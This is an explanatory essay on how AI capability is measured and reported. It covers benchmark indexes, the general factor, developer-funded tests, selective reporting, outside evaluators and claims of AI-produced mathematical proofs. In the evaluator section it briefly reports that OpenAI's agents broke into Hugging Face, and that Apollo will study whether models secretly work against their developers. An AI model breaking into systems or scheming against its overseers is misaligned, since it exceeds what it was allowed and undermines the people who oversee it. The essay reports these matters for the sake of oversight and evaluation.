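Anyone who combines scores has to decide how much each test counts. Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 50 in mathematics, and model B scores 60 in coding and 65 in mathematics.

| Weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding counts three times as much | 72.5 | 61.25 |
| Equal | 65 | 62.5 |
| Mathematics counts three times as much | 57.5 | 63.75 |

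A leads when coding makes up more than three sevenths of the total weight, and B leads when it makes up less. An index with two coding tests and one mathematics test therefore puts A ahead even if its designers weight every test equally. No set of weights is correct for general capability, though a company that mostly needs programming has good reason to give coding more weight.

Similarly, whether GPT-6 Astra looked like an advance in September 2026 depended on the index and its version. Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index but only tied with its predecessor on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Days later, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, on which Astra shared the lead.

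The index has kept changing as tests become too easy or go out of use, so Claude Fable 5.2's leading score in November 2026 is best compared with other models' scores on the same version. A difference between scores from two versions reflects changes in the tests as well as in the models.

The choice of tests matters much less for models that are far apart. Since nearly all tests correlate, almost any reasonable index will rank a leading model of 2026 above a small one from 2023. Zhu mentions a related result for a price index of AI services based on benchmark scores. Removing benchmarks with suspected contamination changed the index considerably but left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The models people argue about are at the top of the leaderboard, where they are so close together that small changes in the tests can reorder them.

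### From a factor to an ability

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how much any of them can do. Subtracting 40 points from every model's score on a mathematics test would not change the correlations or the factor. A strong general factor can therefore appear even if every model is bad at mathematics, or at many things that nobody tested.

Models can also be generally capable without a general factor appearing in their scores. If every model could do every task perfectly, their scores would not differ, so there would be no general factor. A weakening factor can mean that models are specialising, or that some tests have become too easy to distinguish between them.

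Gignac and Szodorai, whose proposal Ilić and Gignac discuss, would apply "AGI" to the pattern of positive correlations itself, at any level of ability. By this definition, a collection of weak models could show AGI. Ilić and Gignac chose "artificial general ability" instead, partly because they had no spatial tests, and left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement. Someone who cites a general factor to support a claim about human-level AI is using "general" in a different sense.

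A general factor doesn't show that each model has a single ability that helps with every task. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that overlap between tests can produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test requires a random 80 of them. Any two tests will share 64 skills on average, and if each skill counts equally, their scores will have a correlation of about 64/80, or 0.8. This is close to the average correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's data, although the example includes no general ability.

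Language models would also show such a pattern because, as Krakauer notes, they train on overlapping text from the internet and developers improve them with known benchmarks in mind. A developer with a large budget can also pay for better training material in law, coding and mathematics at once. Its models will then beat a poorer rival's in all three fields, even if training in one field doesn't improve performance in the others.

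A defender of the general factor can reply that, whatever its cause, it predicts scores on tests that were not used to calculate it. Ruan and colleagues used their components to predict results on complex tasks from the scores of weaker models, and their predictions were more accurate than those based on computing power or model size. Zhu's simple average explained most of the variation in held-out economic benchmarks. General intelligence in people also predicts job performance and educational results, although psychologists have disagreed for a century about what it is.

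This reply works for many practical purposes. A buyer choosing between two models for a task that has no benchmark should probably start with the one that has the higher index, at least if the gap is large. But the prediction is most reliable for tests like those already in the collection, taken by models like those already in the sample. It may fail for a new kind of model, or for a developer that trains specifically for the tests in the index. It also predicts only which model will do better, not whether either will do well. Showing that scores predict results at work would require separate evidence from actual use.

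Experiments could help decide whether a common ability underlies the factor. Researchers could train one copy of a model on extra mathematics and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then compare them on law and programming. If the extra mathematics improved performance on both, that would favour a shared ability over separate skills that merely improve together. Correlations across finished models can't distinguish these explanations, however many models are tested. Kearns says his own study provides no basis for causal claims.

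### Profiles of a single system

Researchers can also describe one system in detail instead of ranking it against others. Burden, who drew the distinction between performance and capability, developed a method with colleagues for inferring a capability profile, which lists how much of each kind of demand a system can handle. They label every task with its demands, such as how far away a reward is, how many obstacles are in the way, and whether the system has to remember an object it can no longer see. They then use a statistical model to estimate the levels of ability that best explain which tasks the system passed and failed.

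They tried this on 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents face simulated versions of tests for animals, and on 30 artificial agents in tasks about hidden objects. Suppose two agents each pass 60% of such tasks, but one fails whenever the reward is far away and the other fails whenever it disappears from view. Their averages are the same, but their profiles differ, and from the profiles one can predict that only the second agent will succeed when the reward is distant but visible.

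Such a profile doesn't depend on which other systems researchers tested, so adding 500 weak models to a leaderboard wouldn't change it. It is also more useful for finding both kinds of error. If a model fails a long reasoning problem that also requires reading a blurry image, its profile may show that the image caused the failure. If the model passes every reasoning test but all the tests were short, the profile should show great uncertainty about how it would do on long ones.

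The method needs much more detailed data than a factor analysis, because researchers have to label each task's demands and vary them separately. If all the tasks with distant rewards also have hidden ones, no statistical method can determine which demand caused the failures. The labels also reflect a theory about what makes tasks hard, and the demands that make tasks hard for people or animals may differ from those that make them hard for a language model. A system with a high level on every labelled demand has shown general capability over the tasks those labels describe, but its profile gives no basis for predicting how it will handle an unlabelled demand.

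## What developers choose to test and disclose, and what outsiders can check

Factor analyses and capability indexes use whatever scores are available, and for a new model many of those come from its developer. A developer can influence a score without fabricating it. It can build or fund the test, and it may see the questions and answers in advance. It can try many versions of a model and submit only one. It also decides which results to publish and how much to explain about its methods.

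These choices distort scores in different ways. Seeing the questions can raise the score of every version a developer tests. Trying many versions can produce a lucky score even on questions the developer has never seen.

### Paying for a test and seeing its questions

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, when other models scored less than 2%. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, points out that the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, had described the problems as "new and unpublished", which should have ruled out contamination. Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until the day of the announcement. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that even then nobody had told the contractors who worked on the benchmark about the funding. Most of them had believed that the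 questions would stay fully private and only Epoch AI would run the test.

Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, and this one, as described, ruled out only training. A developer could still test several versions of a model on the problems and keep the best one, which would inflate its final score. The LessWrong post repeated a second-hand claim that OpenAI used the problems for this kind of validation. A statement from OpenAI's side denied that FrontierMath data had guided o3's development at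 all.

The AI critic Gary Marcus told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying that he believed OpenAI's figure, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, which it was still preparing. Glazer's more cautious position fits the evidence better. OpenAI's access gave it an opportunity to inflate the score, which is a reason to discount the score until someone checks it, but not evidence that OpenAI inflated it.

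A held-out set of 50 problems can reveal only large differences between a model's performance on familiar and unseen problems. If a model's true success rate on unseen problems is 25%, its score on 50 of them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The set would probably be enough to detect a drop from 25% on familiar problems to 5% on unseen ones, but not a drop from 25% to 18%.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI. High scores don't require that access, since OpenAI's own launch post for GPT-6 Astra credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.8% on the hardest tier. Astra scored 97.6%. That tier has 41 private problems, so the two models differ by only four, and access could explain the difference. Comparing Astra's results on the problems OpenAI can see with its results on the rest would help show whether it does.

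### Picking the best of many versions

In April 2025 Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes. Visitors type a request and choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. Many users were confused because Maverick seemed worse to them than lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats a likely explanation from TechCrunch, that Meta had submitted a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get. If so, the score described a different model from the one users had, even if every vote was genuine. Meta denied artificially boosting its results. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later said that the company had "fudged" them.

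*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies used the leaderboard, using records of 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers and a sample of the anonymous models that appeared between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Companies could see the score of each private version and didn't have to publish it. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

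Testing many versions raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Each measured score is the true level plus some luck, so the version with the highest score tends to be the luckiest. About one score in 28 is at least 1.8 standard errors too high, so a company that tests 27 versions can expect to see roughly one. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected inflation is as follows.

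| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess in Arena points, if the standard error is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A standard error of 11 points is consistent with the margins of error of about 22 points on one of Cohere's own tests. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of votes against another model. That is a small advantage, but neighbouring models on the leaderboard are often closer together.

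Meta had 27 private versions to choose from, but Singh and colleagues couldn't see their scores, so they couldn't tell how much choosing among them raised Maverick's score. They did run an experiment with Cohere's models, in which they submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between.

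### The operators' reply

Chatbot Arena's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the two identical models overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The programmer Simon Willison had a similar complaint about the operators' first response, on social media, where they stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. He thought this skipped the most interesting point, that a company can test dozens of models and keep one.

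LMArena's better argument is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release. These votes weren't used to select the model, so the luck averages out as they accumulate. LMArena estimates that a company testing 50 versions, with 3,000 votes, would gain about 11 points at first and nothing in the long run.

The operators also objected to a simulation in the paper, in which private testing added far more. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. If the versions' scores were normally distributed, these gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. LMArena is right that such results depend on the spread the researchers assumed.

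Real versions also differ in quality. Suppose a company tests 27 versions whose true levels have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 11. The top-scoring version should score about 30 points above the average version, with roughly 13 of those points real and 16 due to luck. New votes will remove the luck and leave the 13 points. LMArena considers this a good thing, because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best models.

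Whether the remaining 13 points make it a better model for other purposes depends on how well the voters' tastes match what users need. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't measure performance on the live leaderboard. The experiment still suggests that a model can improve at Arena-style requests without improving much at other tasks.

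Private testing can also supply that training data, because a company receives the prompts that voters send to its models. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and suspected that only some providers knew they could test privately. LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, and that it had tested more unreleased models for Cohere than for OpenAI or xAI.

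Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena lists only publicly available models. If a model's score rests on votes from before its release, LMArena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules deal with most of the luck and with mismatches like the one over Maverick. Companies may still test several private versions, and the policy doesn't require anyone to publish the scores of those they drop. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing the scores of all versions and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

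Most benchmarks have no stream of new votes. If a developer tests many versions on a fixed set of questions and publishes the best score, that score stays inflated by luck until somebody writes new questions. With 50 questions and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 points. If the versions' results were independent, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high on average. The real figure would be lower, since versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right.

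Selective reporting makes even a genuine score weaker evidence. In the earlier Bayesian example, a single pass on the new test raised belief in the skill from 50% to 83%. Suppose the developer had instead made five independent attempts and reported only that the model passed. An unskilled model, with a 20% chance of passing each time, would pass at least once 67% of the time, and a skilled one almost always would. The pass should then raise belief only to 60%. A reader who doesn't know about the other attempts will put too much trust in it.

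### Changes to Astra's launch post

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, took it down, and reposted it within hours. Forlini compared archived copies for Fortune and found that five measures had changed. Some of them later changed back.

| Measure | Model | First copy | Changed to | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
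| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| ExploitBench, recent vulnerabilities | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Coding | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimates. It said it took the post down for a reason unrelated to the scores.

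Only some of the changes favour Astra. The lower FrontierMath scores made its rivals look worse, but the HealthBench revision improved two Anthropic models, and the higher ExploitBench score for Sol narrowed Astra's lead. Several of the changes also amount to only a few test items. On the 41 private FrontierMath problems, Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% is four problems, and Sol's is one. ExploitBench has only 20 vulnerabilities, so Sol's increase from 5.5% to 11.5% is about one vulnerability. Astra scored 39%, well above either figure.

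OpenAI told Forlini that it was considering restoring Sol's 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. A footnote in the later copy instead calls the 5.5% an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and says that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Outsiders can't easily tell from these explanations which figure better describes the product.

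Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that developers can re-run tests quickly and that doing so is "better for their marketing". They also criticised Astra's system card, the technical document that should explain the tests, for giving hardly any details of the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of items. Without that number, the change from 4.2% to 2% is hard to interpret. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 2 points, and the change could easily be chance. With 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

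Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes. He said the model version, its configuration, the harness and the grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. Such a report would have answered most of Forlini's questions with little effort from OpenAI.

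The launch post discloses one form of selection in a note that scores "are the maximum at any effort". A draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, and the published post gave 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's Provider Adapter scores at the maximum and high effort settings respectively, so the change fits OpenAI's stated rule. But customers who don't know in advance which setting will do best on their task should expect performance closer to the average across settings.

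### Results left out

The launch post's tables don't include GDPval, a test of professional tasks that OpenAI built and introduced in 2025. Astra may have done badly on it. OpenAI may also have considered the test too easy or out of date, since the post includes other tests of professional work, among them AutomationBench and two sets of the company's internal tasks. Readers can't tell from one post why OpenAI left GDPval out, or whether it published a result elsewhere. Artificial Analysis had GDPval scores on its leaderboard in July 2026, so outsiders don't have to rely on OpenAI for them.

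OpenAI did include some unflattering results. The post's tables compare Astra with at least one other company's model in 27 rows, and a rival scores higher in five of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Fable 5.1 scored 65% and Astra scored 57.2%.

A developer can mislead through its choice of tests even if every number it publishes is correct. Suppose two equally good models take 20 benchmarks, and the difference between their scores varies by chance from one benchmark to the next, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. If one developer publishes only the 10 benchmarks on which its model did best against the other, its model will appear to lead by about 3 points on average. The other developer could publish the remaining 10 and claim a similar lead.

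The FrontierMath, Llama 4 and Astra cases came to light because a contractor, a competitor or a journalist noticed something, so we can't infer from them how common selective reporting is. To estimate that, researchers could list the benchmarks in successive launch posts, find outside results for those that developers dropped, and check whether new models did worse on them than on those that developers kept. They would have to allow for benchmarks that developers dropped because every model had mastered them.

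Researchers have scored developers on other kinds of disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a zero on whether it names the largest public datasets it trained on, because the company provided no information. Outsiders who don't know what is in the training data have to look for contamination indirectly, for example by changing the test questions.

### Outside tests of capability

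Outsiders can check a capability claim most directly by running the test themselves on hidden items. ARC Prize does this through its ARC Prize Verified programme. ARC Prize recognises a score only if it has tested the system on its hidden puzzles, because developers' self-reported scores are often based on different data and prompts. A panel of academics, including Melanie Mitchell, audits the process.

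ARC Prize announced donations from five AI labs when it announced the programme. It said that the money doesn't influence its testing and that the donors had accepted its standard policy. It also published Astra's much lower Standard score and declined to call the model AGI, which gives some support to this claim. But OpenAI's launch post quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", and it quotes an enthusiastic Epoch AI researcher. ARC Prize's benchmark matters largely because developers want to report scores on it, so the organisation has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if no donor asks for a favour.

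Testing a commercial model usually exposes hidden test items to its developer, but a pilot by AVERI, an AI auditing institute, may offer a way to avoid this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". If the method works on a large scale, an evaluator could reuse hidden items with much less risk of leaking them.

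Some outside safety work also measures capability. For example, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which matters for safety because a model that can do long tasks alone may be more dangerous. Outsiders can also improve a developer's own measurements. METR (2025) reviewed the tests OpenAI used to estimate how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become if someone with bad intentions trained it further. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted 9, and METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. One of these concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test whose earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

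### Control over what evaluators publish

The recent argument over outside evaluators is mostly about safety. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that both had since sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take what they learned to a rival.

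Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but doesn't ask to approve the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters' sources also said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed within days.

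Reuters gives an example of how dependence can affect a report without anyone ordering a change. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but said some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

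In an open letter that more than 100 people had signed by its publication, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), researchers set out what they thought credible evaluation inside a company requires. Among their demands are that:

- developers don't own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings;
- evaluators have full editorial control, with only time-limited redactions for specific reasons such as security and privacy;
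- developers don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions;
- evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

The letter is about assessing risk, but most of these conditions would also make sense for benchmark scores. If an evaluator's fee depends on a model reaching 90%, readers should trust a reported 90% less. Having the access of a senior employee matters less for benchmark scores, since an evaluator can run most benchmarks through the service that customers use.

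In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of this work involves checking the benchmark scores in a launch post, so a favourable report wouldn't show that a model is as capable as OpenAI claims.

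The agreements meet some of the letter's conditions. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report any refusal to confirm.

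Critics think the terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo may talk to, and that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that withholding the supporting evidence could make it hard for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. Zvi welcomes the agreements as credible and useful, but agrees that they don't keep Altman's promise.

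Even a fully independent finding may have little effect. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, so the figure measures only what the public can verify.

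### Remedies and reasons for secrecy

Each way of influencing a score calls for a different remedy, and most remedies have a cost.

| Developer's choice | Possible remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the items | Held-out items | Outsiders can't check hidden items for errors |
| Submitting a special version | Testing the released model | Results arrive after the launch |
| Publishing the best of many results | A plan registered in advance, or full reporting | Someone has to check that the record is complete |
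| Paying for the test | Fees that don't depend on the result | Evaluators still need the developer's cooperation |

When held-out test items are new and secret, nobody needs to inspect a model's training data to know that it never saw them. To prove the same for a public test, a developer would have to open its training data to inspection, and few will do that when competitors could see it. But secrecy also hides mistakes, and errors remained in FrontierMath's mostly private problems for more than a year. Letting a small group of outside experts read the hidden items would reduce this problem.

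To register its tests in advance, a developer would send an outside body a list of the benchmarks, harness, effort setting and number of runs before testing the final model. Readers could then tell planned results from ones the developer selected afterwards. Medical journals have long demanded something similar for clinical trials, and Zhu did it on a small scale for the factor analysis of benchmark scores. A developer could cheat by running the tests first and registering them later, so the method works best if someone else runs the tests. Chen raises the practical objection that everything shifts before a launch, but the plan could name a rule, such as "the released version at its default setting", instead of a particular version.

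Full reporting meets more resistance because competitors can learn what a company is working on from the scores of its unreleased models. Singh and colleagues see no scientific justification for letting favoured companies hide scores, although they accept that testing unreleased models anonymously has legitimate uses. A company could keep its private versions anonymous and still disclose, after a launch, how many it tested and how widely their scores varied. Readers could estimate the likely inflation from the number of versions alone, as in the table for Chatbot Arena, and that number would reveal very little about how the models work.

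Developers have a stronger case for protecting training methods, security details and customers' data than for withholding details of how they ran a benchmark. Reuters reports that information companies regard as trade secrets can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, so conflicts over safety reports are hard to avoid. Readers need much less information to interpret a benchmark score. The number of items in a hallucination test, the test harness and the reason for a revised figure are usually not plausible trade secrets, and a developer that withholds them should expect readers to give its score less weight.

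Paying evaluators independently, for example from a common fund that all developers pay into, would remove one source of pressure on them. It wouldn't remove the pressure METR and Redwood described, which came from needing future access. Legislation can help with that by making outside audits compulsory. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. These audits will check whether a company follows the rules that apply to it, but those rules probably won't cover how it chose the scores in a launch post.

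## Public demonstrations and single achievements

Developers also cite single feats as evidence of general capability, such as a proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A correct proof shows that the system could produce it at least once, with whatever help it had. Later failures can't refute that claim, but it is a narrow one. Inferring more requires knowing how many attempts the developer made, what they cost, how much people helped, how new the result is, and who chose the problem.

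In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes that much of the public evidence on AI and mathematics suffers from severe reporting bias, because developers announce successes and not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) add in *FrontierMath Erdős* that nobody systematically compares models on the same problems, so an older model might have been able to do what made the newest one famous. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from an unreleased version of Astra. Two models already on the market then proved one of these results in ordinary chats, as Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, so part of the achievement was knowing which question to ask.

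### The missing denominator

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the ten results as "a selection". The company put the cost of each below $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Adamczewski and Bloom say that such announcements report successes without the number of attempts.

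If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A system with a 1% success rate has a 10% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 63% in 100, and 99.3% in 500. A system that succeeds half the time will also almost certainly succeed at least once in 500 attempts, so announcing a success after that many attempts is almost no evidence of which system the developer has. If the developer had made only one attempt, a success would be 50 times as likely with the better system.

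Failed attempts don't make a correct proof any less correct. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compares them to losing lottery tickets, which leave the prize unchanged but reduce the profit. How much they matter in practice depends on how hard the proofs are to check. A system that gets one proof in 100 right can be very useful if a computer can reject the other 99, but nearly useless if a specialist has to read them all.

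The denominator of a success rate can count problems or attempts at the same problem, and the choice affects how systems compare. Suppose one system always solves the same 3% of problems, while another has a 3% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, both would average 3%. After 100 attempts at every problem, the first would still have solved 3% of them, and the second about 95%.

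### Open problems with published solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on erdosproblems.com. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew from an earlier post, in which the mathematician Mark Sellke had said only that the problems were "listed as open".

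Fortune (2025) reports that Bloom called Weil's statement "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" means he doesn't personally know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, and that the OpenAI researchers admitted their mistake. The proofs were other people's published work, so the claim of novelty was false, and checking the proofs would not have exposed that.

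GPT-5 had still shown a useful skill in finding scattered papers that used inconsistent terminology. The embarrassment was also poor evidence about what models would soon be able to do. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Bloom, who had objected to the earlier claim, counts this among three AI solutions that he considers "a watershed moment".

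Bloom also says that many of the other Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom describe one project for which the number of problems attempted is known. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-writing agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into the proof-checking language Lean. The agent resolved nine (2.5%), several of which were only parts or variants of a problem.

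### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of 11 mathematicians published ten research questions for AI systems. According to *First Proof* (2026), each question had come up in the research of a mathematician who had then solved it but not posted the answer online. The group published the answers in encrypted form and revealed them about a week later. Models couldn't have memorised the solutions, and developers couldn't choose questions that suited their models. However, the questions test only the last and best-defined stage of research, after somebody has worked out what to ask.

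The group tried public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the models produced confidently presented proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions, as it describes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). It first said that at least six of the proofs were probably correct, but mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of them, and OpenAI later lowered its count to five.

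OpenAI's result is hard to compare with the group's. Human experts worked alongside its model, although the organisers wanted all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that "the methodology we employed leaves a lot to be desired". The higher count could reflect a better model, more help, or more generous marking.

Everyone had trouble with marking. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that models cite published results as if they were stronger than they are, or make crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations. A referee who checks the places where people usually go wrong may miss these errors.

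The organisers therefore ran a stricter second round with ten new questions. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) lists the four systems they tested: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one referee gave a proof a passing grade, judging it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

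The total of seven includes every problem that at least one of the four systems passed, so it can overstate what a user of one system should expect. Four systems that each solved a different one or two problems could produce the same total. The referees also assessed more than correctness. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, report that the successful arguments for three problems differed from the known solution, which is some evidence of originality. Several other solutions failed to credit earlier work to a degree that would count as plagiarism in a human submission.

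### FrontierMath Erdős

For FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his site. He wanted the most difficult and interesting ones, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, and must submit a Lean proof or disproof of the conjecture.

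A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A model with a true success rate of 4% would have about a 6% chance of solving none, so these scores alone don't firmly establish that Astra is better than the other four.

Astra's full run cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions. That is about $10,000 per solution, which may be cheap for important mathematics. The two successful attempts themselves cost $218 and $247. If Epoch AI had announced only those attempts, readers might have thought that a publishable solution to a famous problem costs about $250, when the full cost per solution was about 40 times as much.

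Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts together solved five problems and cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | Unsolved | 0 of 172 |

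About 7% of these attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same 7% chance, the chance of six successes in six attempts at problem 74 would be less than one in a million. Astra could therefore solve a few problems reliably but could not solve most of them within a handful of attempts. Problems 548 and 571 fall in between, so a single attempt at either could easily have given the wrong impression.

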